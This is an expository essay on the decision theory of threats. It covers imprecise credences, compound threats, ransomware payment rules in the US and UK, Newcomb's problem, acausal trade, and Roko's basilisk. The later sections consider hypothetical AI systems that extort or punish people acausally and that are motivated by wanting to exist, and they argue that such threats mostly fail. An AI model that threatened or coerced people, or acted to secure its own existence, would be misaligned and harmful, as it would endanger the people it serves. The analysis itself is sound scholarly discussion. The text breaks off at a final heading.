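| Maximality: reject an option only if another is better on every probability in the set | Either | Either |
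| E-admissibility: allow any option that is best on some probability in the set | Either | Either |
| Greaves's restrictive rule: allow an option only if no other is better on any probability in the set | Neither | Neither |

Caution therefore doesn't always favour paying. If Bob prepares for the worst, he pays when he is unsure whether Alice will carry out her threat, but refuses when he is unsure whether she will keep her word. The tie under minimax regret depends on the numbers chosen. If Alice demanded $1,100, Bob could lose up to $1,600 by paying wrongly but only $1,400 by refusing wrongly, so under that rule he should refuse.

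Greaves also considers a rule that makes it indeterminate whether Bob may pay. If some probabilities in the set favour paying and others favour refusing, there is no fact about which choice is allowed. One clause of her definition has "all" where her argument needs "any", but her meaning is clear. She thinks this rule explains the discomfort of such decisions better than a rule that allows both choices. It does not help Bob, who still has to choose whether to pay.

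A wide range of probabilities can still favor one option. Suppose q could be anything from 0.05 to 0.60, but p is always 0.20 higher because Bob is unsure only about how common unconditional harmers are. His expected loss is between $1,500 and $7,000 if he pays and between $2,500 and $8,000 if he refuses. Interval dominance, a weaker rule that rejects an option only if its lowest expected loss is higher than another option's highest, allows both because the ranges overlap. Maximality allows only paying, because its expected loss is $1,000 lower for every pair of probabilities in the set.

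The choice of rule also affects how much Bob should spend on information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats the decision rule as part of the definition of that value. If Bob follows Γ-maximin, he should pay nothing to learn the exact value of p, because in the worst case he would learn that it is 0.55 and pay Alice anyway. If he follows minimax regret, he should spend up to $1,500, because knowing p would save him from choosing wrongly. Maximality and E-admissibility may allow several options, so Bob would need a further rule for choosing among them before he could put a single value on information.

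Bob cannot calculate which rule is correct. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), a paper on health economics, separates describing uncertainty from choosing a rule. It bases the choice on how conservative the decision-makers are and how much ambiguity they can tolerate.

In the magic stranger case, imprecise credences support a weaker conclusion than cancellation does. Suppose the stranger demands $5, h is a quadrillion times that amount, and Bob's range for p − q runs from minus one in a trillion to plus one in a trillion. Bob's expected gain from paying is then between −$5,005 and +$4,995. Under maximality, he is permitted either to refuse or to pay, and he would still be permitted to pay if the stranger demanded $4,000. To show that he must refuse, Bob would need a reason to think that every value in the range is below c/h.

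### Setting aside what is unclear

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about the future is so poor that estimates of the overall good an action does should be severely indeterminate. *Announcing*, the notice of an essay competition on this claim, reported that it had attracted little public response and no definitive critique. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a paper that DiGiovanni co-wrote, propose a way to decide anyway. Their method, bracketing, sets aside the people for whom it is unclear which option is better. It comes in two versions:

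- Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest.
- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, and chooses an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one.

Bracketing may help a government decide whether to ransom a hostage, though it can't help Bob with Alice's threat if all the effects fall on him. Suppose, as before, that paying lowers the hostage's chance of not coming home from 75 to 20 percent, but that m, the number of additional kidnappings, could be anything from −0.2 to 1. A negative m means that paying leads to fewer kidnappings. It is then unclear whether paying is better for future victims as a group, or better overall. Both versions of bracketing leave the future victims out and imply that the government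 should pay.

Suppose the government rules out the hopeful possibility, so that m is between 0 and 1. Paying is never better for future victims and may be worse, so refusing is better for them. Paying is still better for the hostage, and the overall comparison is still unclear, so neither version determines whether to pay. It is strange that the government gets a definite answer only if it is less certain about how paying affects future victims.

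Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can recommend an option that is worse overall whatever happens. Suppose paying gives one unit of benefit to Bob and ten to either Carol or Dave. Refusing gives Bob nothing, but gives 20 units to whichever of the other two would get nothing if he paid. If Bob has no idea who would benefit from which choice, he can't tell which is better for Carol or which is better for Dave. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves them both out and tells him to pay, although refusing would produce 20 units in total and paying only 11.

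*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) nevertheless presents the bottom-up version as a person-centred response to cluelessness. That version's answer depends on treating Carol and Dave separately. If they share a household and Bob counts them as one beneficiary, refusing is clearly better for the household by ten units, so he should refuse under bottom-up bracketing. Kollin and colleagues allow beneficiaries to be people, short episodes in their lives, or regions of space and time. How Bob divides them can therefore determine whether he pays, as it did under the principle of indifference.

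## Simple threats and threats that punish compliance

The risk that Bob will be harmed for refusing to pay Alice can be cancelled by an opposite risk only if somebody is ready to harm him for paying. This could be a third person who threatens to punish him if he gives in to Alice. Some governments penalise real victims for paying, so the likelihood of such a threat can't be judged only by how contrived it sounds. It can sound contrived because it makes no sense until Alice has made her own threat.

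### Simple and compound threats

A simple threat depends only on whether the target does a stated act, as with Alice's demand that Bob pay her $1,000. A compound threat depends on how the target responds to another threat. Suppose Erin, a rival of Alice's, tells Bob that she will do him $10,000 of harm if he gives in to Alice. Erin wants only to keep Alice from getting the money.

A threat can have several parts without being compound:

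| What the threatener tells Bob | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay me and keep quiet, or I'll press the button." | Simple | It makes two demands, but neither is about another threat |
| "Pay me, or I'll lock your files and publish them." | Simple | It threatens two harms, as in double extortion, and both punish refusal |
| "If you give in to Alice's threat, I'll harm you." | Compound | The condition is his response to Alice's threat |
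| "If you send Alice money for any reason, I'll harm you." | Simple | The condition is an act, whether or not Alice has threatened him |

A gang that takes a ransom and then demands another has made a second simple threat. Paying the first ransom may have made the second demand more likely, but the gang isn't punishing the victim for having paid.

Compound threats can also favour paying. If a shop would sack a cashier for resisting a robber, the cashier loses more by refusing.

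Erin's threat raises q in the payment rule. In the earlier case, p is 0.3 and q is 0.05, so Bob expects to lose $3,000 by refusing and $1,500 by paying. If he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Erin would harm him for paying, q rises to 0.25. (Strictly, q is now the expected number of $10,000 harms, because Alice and Erin might both act.) Paying now costs him $3,500 on average, so he should refuse. The two options would cost him the same if the chance of Erin harming him for paying were 15 percent.

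Bob has the same reasons to doubt Erin as he has to doubt Alice. If there is also a 5 percent chance that Erin would harm him for refusing, p rises to 0.35 and the two choices tie at $3,500.

If the punishment for paying differs in size from Alice's harm, it is easier to write it separately. Let t be the probability that someone punishes Bob for paying and f what the punishment costs him. He should then pay if

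c + t × f < (p − q) × h

where p and q now refer only to Alice. A certain punishment works exactly like a higher demand.

### The simplicity argument

In one online discussion of whether imagined future AI systems could extort people alive today, a sceptic argued that nobody can know what such a system would want. The sceptic said that two possible systems might hate each other, and that one might torture people for having helped the other. A worried reader replied that a system that punishes people for failing to help it seemed more likely than a rival that punishes people for obeying the first system.

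The sceptic added that when someone gives in to the most aggressive extorters, other agents have a reason to threaten that person for giving in. The worried reader accepted that many possible systems would have this incentive, but still thought a simple threat was more likely than one that punishes compliance.

This reply can be made formal using Solomonoff induction, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit (binary digit) in its description. A description of Erin's threat must include a description of Alice's, plus something more. If the addition takes 10 bits, the compound threat is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than the simple one. If Bob's credence in some far-fetched simple threat is one in a billion, his credence in the matching compound threat is about one in a trillion, which offsets less than 0.1 percent of the expected harm from refusing.

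### Threats against obeying threats

Someone could also threaten to punish people for obeying Erin. When another participant promised to side against anyone who helps extorters, the worried reader asked about an endless hierarchy of enforcers, each committed to punishing those below. If every level can have another above it, it isn't obvious which side would have the advantage.

Call Alice's threat level 1. Level 2 punishes Bob for giving in to level 1, level 3 punishes him for giving in to level 2, and so on. Odd levels therefore punish refusing Alice and add to p, while even levels punish paying her and add to q. Let d be the probability of the level 1 threat, and suppose each level is less likely than the one below by the same factor s, which is between 0 and 1. Then

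p − q = d − d × s + d × s² − d × s³ + …

Everything after the first term equals the whole series multiplied by −s. If S is the total, then S = d − s × S, which gives

S = d/(1 + s)

Since s is less than 1, the total is always more than half of d. The higher levels therefore weaken Bob's reason to pay by less than half and never give him an overall reason to refuse.

The result is less comfortable if the hierarchy stops at level 2, because no third level then restores part of what the second removed. The total is d × (1 − s), which is still positive but can be close to zero:

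| Value of s | Share of d left with two levels | Share of d left with endless levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 53% |

Bob should pay Alice only if p − q exceeds 10 percentage points, so a positive total isn't always enough. If d is 0.25, the total of the endless series is at least 12.5 points whatever the value of s, so he should pay. If d is 0.15 and s is 0.6, the total is about 9.4 points and he should refuse, although he would have paid without the higher levels. The threshold matters less for the stranger with magic powers, who can make up for a halved p − q by threatening twice as many people.

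### What the series assumes

The calculation assumes one threat at each level and the same harm at every level. Far-fetched threats give Bob little reason to expect either.

If Erin threatens 2,000 times as much harm as Alice, her threat carries almost twice the expected harm, even though it is 1,024 times less likely. Describing the larger harm also takes extra bits, but perhaps not many, as with the mugger's huge numbers. If the harm grows from level to level faster than the probability falls, the terms of the series get larger and the series has no total.

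There may also be many compound threats for each simple one. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and if each completed the description of a different threat to punish payment, those threats would together be as likely as the simple threat. Most of the strings would presumably describe something else or nothing at all, but nobody has counted. Simple threats may also come in many versions, so the relevant comparison is between the total probabilities of the two kinds.

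The figure of 10 bits is also uncertain, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Using a different language can easily change the gap between two descriptions by 10 bits. In a language with a short instruction for "whoever gives in to a threat", Erin's addition might add almost no length.

A compound threat can even be the shorter of the two. Erin could threaten everyone who gives in to extortion, without mentioning Alice, the button or the $1,000. In the online discussion, the participant who had promised to side against those who help extorters argued similarly that a general agreement to prevent extortion is simpler than the oddly specific reasons someone might have for practising it. So the worried reader's argument works against a threat that punishes obedience to one extorter, but is much weaker against a general rule against giving in.

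### The opposite demand

Someone who wants Bob to refuse doesn't have to mention Alice's threat. "Don't send Alice money, or else" is only one word longer than "Send Alice money, or else". If that word adds one bit of complexity, the opposite threat is half as likely and offsets half of the expected harm from refusing. The factor of 1,024 applies only if the punisher first describes Alice's threat.

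Rivals who simply want the same money are a different case. Suppose Alice and Erin each demand Bob's last $1,000, and each will do $10,000 of harm unless she gets it. If Bob pays Alice, Erin will harm him, but she would also harm him if he paid nobody. Erin's demand therefore gives him no reason to keep the money, though it might give him a reason to pay her instead. The sceptic's two hostile AI systems count against obedience only if the second punishes people for helping the first, and not merely for failing to help the second.

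### Who wants the target to refuse

The length of a threat's description is a poor guide to how likely a person is to make it, because people make threats for reasons. Those reasons favour the simple threat in one respect, since a person who asks for money usually wants it. The worried reader argued similarly that wanting to exist is a more natural motive for an AI system than wanting to punish those who help create some other system, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that exists.

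But anyone who loses when Bob pays has a motive to punish him. Alice's rivals lose if she spends the money on competing with them. Her future victims lose if Bob's $1,000 encourages her to continue. Together, they may lose much more than she gains.

Future victims are unlikely to threaten Bob themselves. They don't know they will be victims, and each would pay the whole cost of punishing him while others got most of the benefit. A government can act for all of them. It can also carry out threats more cheaply than Alice can, because it already has courts and can collect a fine instead of spending $500 to press a button.

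### Sanctions in the United States

The United States does not forbid all ransom payments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions, strongly discourages them, but they break sanctions law only if the money goes to someone with whom Americans may not deal. The rules generally forbid US persons to deal directly or indirectly with people and organisations on a sanctions list or with places under a comprehensive embargo. OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) explains how these rules apply to ransom payments, but it has no legal force of its own.

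These rules are a simple threat by the definition above, because they apply to dealings with a listed gang whether or not the gang has threatened anyone. But they still punish compliance, so the difference between simple and compound threats may matter little to a victim.

Liability is strict, so OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was paying a sanctioned gang. Not knowing who the threatener is therefore adds to the expected cost of paying. The company in the earlier example faces a $100,000 demand and should pay if doing so lowers the probability of a $400,000 leak by more than 25 percentage points. If it also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that paying will bring a $250,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $50,000, and paying must lower the probability of a leak by more than 37.5 points to be worthwhile. The gang's identity thus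 matters to the company even if knowing it wouldn't help predict whether the gang will keep its word.

Applying for a licence to pay is unlikely to help, because OFAC reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Reporting the attack promptly and completely, and continuing to cooperate, helps more. OFAC treats this as a significant mitigating factor and is then more likely to respond privately with a warning or no action. If reporting cut the company's expected penalty to $10,000, the threshold would fall to 27.5 points.

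The rules also apply to insurers, banks and security firms that handle payments for victims, so a company willing to take the risk may struggle to find anyone to deliver the money. OFAC's sanctions list also changes. The developer of CryptoLocker was added in December 2016, more than two years after police shut down the network that spread it. A sanctioned gang has good reason to hide its name from its victims.

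### The planned British ban

The British government intends to go further and ban ransomware payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, as the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks but could still pay. The ban is a true compound threat because it applies to payments demanded by any ransomware criminal.

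The ban is not yet law. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, the government opened a consultation in January 2025 and decided on a targeted ban that July, after nearly three quarters of respondents supported one. The idea seemed to have stalled earlier in 2026. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws. The government now intends to put the ban into the National Security Bill, but it has given no timetable. The December announcement also left out a July 2025 proposal to require businesses outside the ban to notify the government before paying.

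| | US sanctions rules | Planned UK ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not pay | US persons generally, including firms that pay for others | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Which payments | Those to sanctioned people, groups or places | Any ransomware payment |
| Whether the gang's identity matters | Yes | No |
| Penalty for paying | Civil penalties, even for an unknowing violation | Details not yet published; press reports mention fines |

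Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) attributes the report of fines to the BBC and adds that the ban will also cover payments to criminals who only steal data and don't lock it.

The government wants the ban to remove the attackers' gain, which requires almost every covered victim to obey. If a gang spends $5,000 on each attack and collects $100,000 from each victim who pays, it profits whenever more than one victim in 20 pays. The ban also works only if gangs choose their victims. At a workshop that the think tank RUSI held in early 2025, some participants doubted that a ban would prevent many attacks, because most attackers are opportunists who don't target Britain in particular. They estimated that British victims make up less than 10 percent of the world total.

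Help Net Security also cites the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that fewer than 30 percent of ransomware victims worldwide paid in 2025. If 5 percent of all victims are British and 30 percent of them pay, a ban that stopped all of those payments would lower the worldwide rate by only 1.5 percentage points. An attacker who picks victims at random would hardly notice the change.

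Attackers who do choose their victims may turn to private companies that can still pay, as predicted in Computer Weekly and by a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. The ban would then protect hospitals partly by shifting attacks to those companies, much as news of a prisoner exchange in Colombia led kidnappers to switch from one kind of hostage to another.

The hardest cases are those in which refusing does great harm. Suppose a gang demands $500,000 from a hospital that would suffer $10 million of harm without its records, and paying would lower the probability of that harm by 50 percentage points. Paying would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, for a net benefit of $4.5 million after the ransom. If the government were certain to fine the hospital for paying, the fine would have to exceed $4.5 million to make refusing cheaper. If the hospital thought there was only an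 even chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $9 million.

The government may well hesitate to carry out its threat, because fining a public hospital takes public money from an institution that has just suffered an attack, and the public may sympathise with managers who paid to protect their patients. Collecting an ordinary fine does not have these drawbacks. A gang that expects the government to back down still has a reason to attack. If the government does hold firm, the hospitals that obey bear the harm from any gang that attacks anyway.

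## Threats between agents that cannot communicate

A fine for paying a ransom deters a hospital only if its managers know about it. Some decision theorists have asked whether a threat could work without any message, between agents too far apart in space or time to contact each other. Each agent would have to predict what the other would do and act accordingly. This is called acausal bargaining, and explanations of it usually start with a puzzle about two boxes of money.

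### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick published it in 1969. Box A is open and contains $1,000. Box B is closed. The player may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is nearly always right has already guessed her choice. He put $1 million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, players who take only box B get $900,000 on average, and players who take both boxes get $101,000. Taking only box B earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But the predictor made his guess before the player chose, so she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in box B.

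Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes for that reason. They accept that the player's choice is evidence of what box B contains, but deny that this gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind, because her choice can't change the contents. Before the prediction, they would advise her to bind herself to taking only box B, since that would cause the predictor to fill it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one.

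Even a causal decision theorist might take one box if the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of the player. She can't be sure that she isn't the simulated player, whose choice determines what goes into the box. If she thinks there is an even chance that she is, and she wants the real player to get the money, taking one box brings an expected $500,000 and costs an expected $500.

### Cooperating without a message

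*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends. Twenty people receive the same invitation and must reply without consulting one another. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. The organiser tells them he chose them because they think alike about such puzzles.

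Each player gets $38 if all of them cooperate and $5 if all of them defect, but defecting adds $5 to a player's winnings whatever the others do. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theorists recommend defecting, since one player's reply has no effect on the others' replies. Hofstadter thought that players who reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion. He called this superrationality.

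The players don't have to be exact copies of one another. On Hofstadter's view, a player should give up the $5 if each of the others is at least 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate when he does. With 1,000 other players, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea to a very large universe, where many distant agents may face similar choices. He thinks the idea matters little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another.

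Agents might also cooperate by predicting each other. Two programs that can read each other's code could each cooperate if they predict that the other will. But if each predicts by simulating the other, it must also simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on without end. The researcher Andrew Critch thinks short proofs would work better than simulation. Raemon, a moderator of the online forum LessWrong, quotes his account in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a set of answers for anxious readers.

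Critch relies on a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x stand for "both programs cooperate" and ☐x for "x is provable". Each program cooperates if it can prove the statement ☐x → x, which means that if their cooperation is provable, it will happen. The proof that they do cooperate takes six steps:

1. If x is true, so is ☐x → x, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if x is provable, ☐x → x is provable too. In symbols, ☐x → ☐(☐x → x).
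3. By the programs' rules, ☐(☐x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give ☐x → x.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of ☐x → x, so that statement is provable: ☐(☐x → x).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

Each program needs exact information about the other's rule, but does not have to simulate the other. Someone must also have had a reason to give each program its rule.

### What a silent threat requires

Suppose Alice and Bob can't communicate. She would like him to do something for her, and would harm him if she worked out that he hadn't. This is a threat only in a loose sense, since she can't tell him about it. It can serve her purpose only if four conditions hold:

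- Alice exists, or will exist.
- She can predict or find out how Bob chooses.
- Bob can work out what she wants.
- His choice depends on whether she would really carry out the threat, and she carries it out for that reason.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Let r₁ be the probability that Bob complies if Alice would carry out the threat, and r₀ the probability that he complies if she wouldn't. Being willing to carry it out pays off for her only if

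(r₁ − r₀) × g > (1 − r₁) × k

The left side is what she gains from the extra compliance, and the right side is what she loses from his refusals. When she could write to him, she could raise r₁ above r₀ by leaving a deposit with a friend or by punishing an earlier victim. Without communication, the difference between r₁ and r₀ depends on how well Bob can work out what she would do.

Suppose he complies when he thinks she would carry out the threat and refuses when he thinks she wouldn't. With the usual figures of $1,000 for g and $500 for k, she should carry out the threat only if he would guess right more than 60 percent of the time, whichever kind of agent she is. If his guesses are no better than a coin toss, she should never carry it out, however little it would cost her.

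Bob has no message to suggest that Alice exists, either. In a large enough universe, some agent somewhere would make almost any threat. But that tells him nothing about how common such agents are compared with agents who would harm him for complying. (Nor does his ignorance show that the two kinds cancel.)

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed case comes from a 2010 post by a LessWrong user called Roko. He argued that a future AI system built to benefit humanity might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI and hadn't given enough money to reduce them, because expecting the punishment would have made them give more. The argument is nicknamed "Roko's basilisk", after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because it was supposed to endanger anyone who read it.

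*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko concluded nobody should build such a system, and that he was not asking anyone to give money. Other users quickly rejected his argument, both as a reason to support AI safety work and as a reason to oppose it.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban backfired because outsiders took it as proof that LessWrong's users believed Roko, and the users had little opportunity to say otherwise. Yudkowsky hadn't thought that Roko was right, but he later explained that he had been shocked to see someone publish an idea they thought would harm readers.

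Newcomb's problem meets all four conditions because its inventor stipulated them. Roko's case doesn't clearly meet any of them:

| Condition | Newcomb's problem | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| The other party exists | Yes | It is one of many systems that people might build |
| It can predict the target | It has a long record of success | It would have to reconstruct his reasoning from whatever records survive |
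| The target knows what it wants | The rules tell the player | He has to guess |
| The target knows how it will respond | It fills the box by a known rule | He can't tell a real threat from a pretended one |

### Why pretending is cheaper

In a 2014 statement that Raemon reproduces, Yudkowsky begins with the problem Alice faces once Bob has refused. Punishment uses up resources and can't change what people have already done, so an AI system that follows causal decision theory would have no reason to carry out the threat.

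Yudkowsky didn't regard this as decisive, because not everyone accepts causal decision theory. He had proposed a rival theory, under which agents with enough knowledge of each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld argues that even a causal agent would modify itself to behave like a non-causal agent in some Newcomb-like problems. But a participant in the online discussion of extortion by imagined AI systems pointed out that this gives the agent a reason to honour only bargains that begin after the change. It would still have no reason to punish people who made their choices earlier. Nobody can rule out, however, that a system would have a non-causal theory from the start.

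Yudkowsky's other objection applies even then. The system would do best if people believed the threat and it never used any resources to carry it out. It would have a reason to do more than pretend only if a person knew it well enough to tell whether it would follow through. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, including him, could know it that well even if they tried. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from simulating one in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. He would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting that.

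A rough prediction may be enough. The worried reader in that discussion noted that people who can't predict a chess program's moves still know that it would usually rather lose a pawn than a queen. A commenter on Raemon's page asked why a threatener wouldn't follow through if doing so made compliance only slightly more likely. In principle, it might follow through even then. If Alice stood to gain a million times what she would lose by following through, Bob would have to guess right only about 50.00003 percent of the time.

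But Bob's guesses about Alice must be better than chance, and a rough model of her may not be enough for that. His idea of her comes from an argument he has read or thought of, and that argument would be the same whether or not she would carry out the threat. The chess example also gives a worried reader reason to doubt the threat. We can predict that a good chess program won't give up a queen for nothing, and by the same reasoning a capable threatener won't give up resources for nothing.

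A stronger version of the reply is that Alice and Bob might go through the same short piece of reasoning. The reasoning that leads him to expect the harm would then lead her to inflict it, so he could ignore everything else about her mind. Cooperation between people who think alike depends on a similar link. But Alice can follow the reasoning as far as Bob does, notice that he can't check whether she acts on it, and save the resources she would need to inflict the harm. To rule this out, Bob would have to know what the rest of her mind does with the conclusion, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows that.

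Alice might also use a rough model of Bob that predicts only what typical people do when they think about such threats. But most people ignore them, so a threat aimed at typical people would usually fail. Bob's own decision would hardly affect her prediction, so she would have little reason to make her treatment of him depend on his decision.

These obstacles may be much smaller between two advanced AI systems. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal extortion of humans by AI probably doesn't work, but worried about what will happen once AI exists. Yudkowsky allowed that two systems with strong knowledge of each other might be able to cooperate with confidence. The same knowledge could let one recognise a real threat from the other. It would then need a policy of refusing when it doesn't know the other's payoffs, and would have to hope the other hadn't committed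 itself regardless.

### Guessing the demand

Bob also has to work out what Alice wants. If nobody can know what a future extorter would demand, as the sceptic in the online discussion held, threatening people is pointless. A small chance that Bob guesses correctly doesn't make the threat worthwhile if a wrong guess harms Alice as much as a right one helps her. The table shows how often Bob would have to comply for the threat to be worthwhile, assuming that he complies only with real threats and that carrying one out costs Alice $500.

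| Chance that Bob's effort helps Alice | Her average gain when he complies | How often he must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | More than 33% of the time |
| 75% | $500 | More than 50% |
| 55% | $100 | More than 83% |
| 50% | Nothing | The threat is never worthwhile |

A worried reader could object that Bob knows something about the AI system's demands, because almost any such system would want to exist. This is a good objection, but Bob still can't use it to decide what to do. An act that makes one possible system more likely makes others less likely, and he can't tell which he would be helping.

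The reader answered that a slightly altered system might regard itself as the same one, much as a person does after losing a brain cell. Then Bob wouldn't have to identify the system exactly. But if his efforts can only replace one system with a near copy, they matter little to either system. If they can decide between very different systems, he needs to know which one he is favouring.

All the systems that don't care about people might act as a bloc, since each prefers existing to not existing. The sceptic saw no reason to think they would be natural allies, because they would differ from one another about as much as they differed from systems that do care about people. The systems that do care might even be the largest single group. Neither side had evidence about what the systems that don't care would agree on.

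In another discussion, a questioner accepted that opposite demands leave Bob free to do as he likes, but feared that he would then be harmed whatever he did, so that simply knowing about acausal extortion would be dangerous. But if knowing about many opposite demands doesn't move Bob towards any of them, no threatener gains by carrying out its threat. Only an agent that harms people unconditionally would still harm him, and it would do so whether or not he had heard of acausal extortion.

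### Trading under the same ignorance

Acausal trade faces some of the same obstacles. A distant trader would also like to receive a favour from Bob without returning it. Oesterheld avoids this difficulty by relying on similarity between agents instead of detailed predictions. If Bob would accept favours without returning them, he should expect agents who reason like him to do the same.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little of it remains. He can use his resources to gain one more unit of what he values, or to create a flourishing society worth 100 units to distant agents who care about other things. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art and interesting things has plenty of them, but could relieve a great deal of suffering with few resources. If she could also give 100 units by giving up one, he should help agents who share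 her values as long as doing so makes her more than 1 percentage point more likely to help agents who share his.

Similarity between agents discourages threats. When Alice threatens Bob and he pays, she gains the $1,000 that he loses. When he refuses and she carries out the threat, they lose $10,500 between them. If targets refuse one time in ten and those threats are carried out, an agent who is equally likely to be the threatener or the target loses an average of $525 per threat. Agents who reason alike and don't know which position they will occupy therefore have reason to help one another and not to make threats. An agent who knows it will always be the stronger party has much less reason to refrain.

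The proofs that Critch describes also suit trade better than threats, because two programs can each have a reason to adopt the rule that leads them to cooperate. The six steps would still work if x stood for "Alice threatens and Bob pays", but Bob would have no reason to adopt his half of the rule.

### Benefiting an average of unknown values

Bob can't identify any particular distant trading partner. Oesterheld proposes that everyone who reasons this way should pursue the same compromise goal, a weighted sum of what all of them value. If u₁ to uₙ measure how good an outcome is for each of the n agents, the compromise is

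u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where each λ is the weight on one agent's values. The form comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if the compromise ranks uncertain prospects consistently, and ranks one at least as high as another whenever every agent does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum with no negative weights.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so Bob could even put all the weight on himself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights because favouring oneself wastes chances to trade. Suppose two agents in similar positions can each take 10 units for themselves or give the other 11. If both favour themselves by more than 10 percent, both take the 10, although each would have got 11 if both had given.

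If the total value is the sum of each agent's contribution, agents who can't communicate don't need to coordinate, because each can do its part without knowing what the others are doing. But some values don't add up this way. For instance, an agent might want a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture to exist somewhere and not care about a second proof.

The less Bob knows about an agent's values, the less they influence what he does, even if he gives them full weight. Suppose an act would be worth either 10 units or −10 to some distant agent. If Bob is 80 percent sure that it would be good for her, he counts it as 6 units. If he has no idea, he counts it as zero and acts on other agents' values.

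Impartial weights are hard to define, though. Multiplying all of one agent's numbers by 100 leaves her own choices unchanged but gives her 100 times as much influence on the sum. One remedy is to rescale everyone's numbers so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Oesterheld objects that an agent who cares mainly about something nearly unattainable would then have almost no influence. A millionaire might also have to devote half her wealth to a beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would be better off not taking part.

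*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), accepts that such asymmetries make the proposal messy but doesn't treat them as a reason to reject it. According to CLR's *Overview*, researchers were still publishing on the idea in 2025, but it isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### Averaging conflicting demands

It might seem that Bob could treat unknown threateners the same way and do whatever satisfies their demands on average. This fails because a demand is usually all or nothing. Take the earlier case of Alice and Erin as rivals for Bob's last $1,000, and suppose that each is certain to carry out her threat unless she gets all of it:

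| What Bob does | Payment | Harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays one of them in full | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Refuses both | Nothing | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Gives each of them $500 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

Compromising between the two demands is worse here than refusing both, although splitting money is reasonable when two people value it equally. If the demands are exact opposites, averaging them gives Bob no particular action to take, and he may end up violating both.

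Weighting each threatener's share by the harm they would do rewards whoever makes the worst threat. If Bob divides his money this way, Alice and Erin start with equal shares, but Alice can raise hers to 90 percent by threatening $90,000 of harm. A threatener who can name any number can get nearly all of Bob's money.

Bob can avoid this by taking into account what Alice and Erin value but ignoring their threats, so that neither gains anything by making one. This amounts to refusing threats, and it protects him only from threateners who would have foreseen it. He may not even have to consider their values, since Oesterheld argues that an agent benefits from helping only those who take part in the cooperation themselves. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2010, that agents should accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He called this an obvious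 equilibrium, but admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally.

### Acausal normalcy

Critch thinks writers on the subject have paid too much attention to deals between two agents. If distant agents can reason about one another at all, there are probably many of them, so it makes more sense to ask what nearly all of them would accept. They could settle on shared norms and refuse to trade with those who break them. He calls this "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of the norms to resemble ordinary human morality. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home without consent.

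An embargo could make extortion unprofitable even when targets often give in. Suppose Alice loses $400 worth of trade with others whenever she makes a threat. To come out ahead, she has to be paid more than 60 percent of the time, instead of one third. If she loses $1,000 worth, she can't come out ahead even if every target pays.

Critch gives a reason to expect opposition to extortion, but he doesn't show that the opposition would be effective. Other agents would have to work out that Alice had made a threat, and they would have to care. People often leave animals out of their agreements, and advanced agents might likewise leave out humans. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically. Raemon finds his account useful but calls the subject unsettled, and mentions arguments that superintelligent systems would use neither simulations nor proofs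 to predict one another.

### Why moderators advise worried readers not to dwell on it

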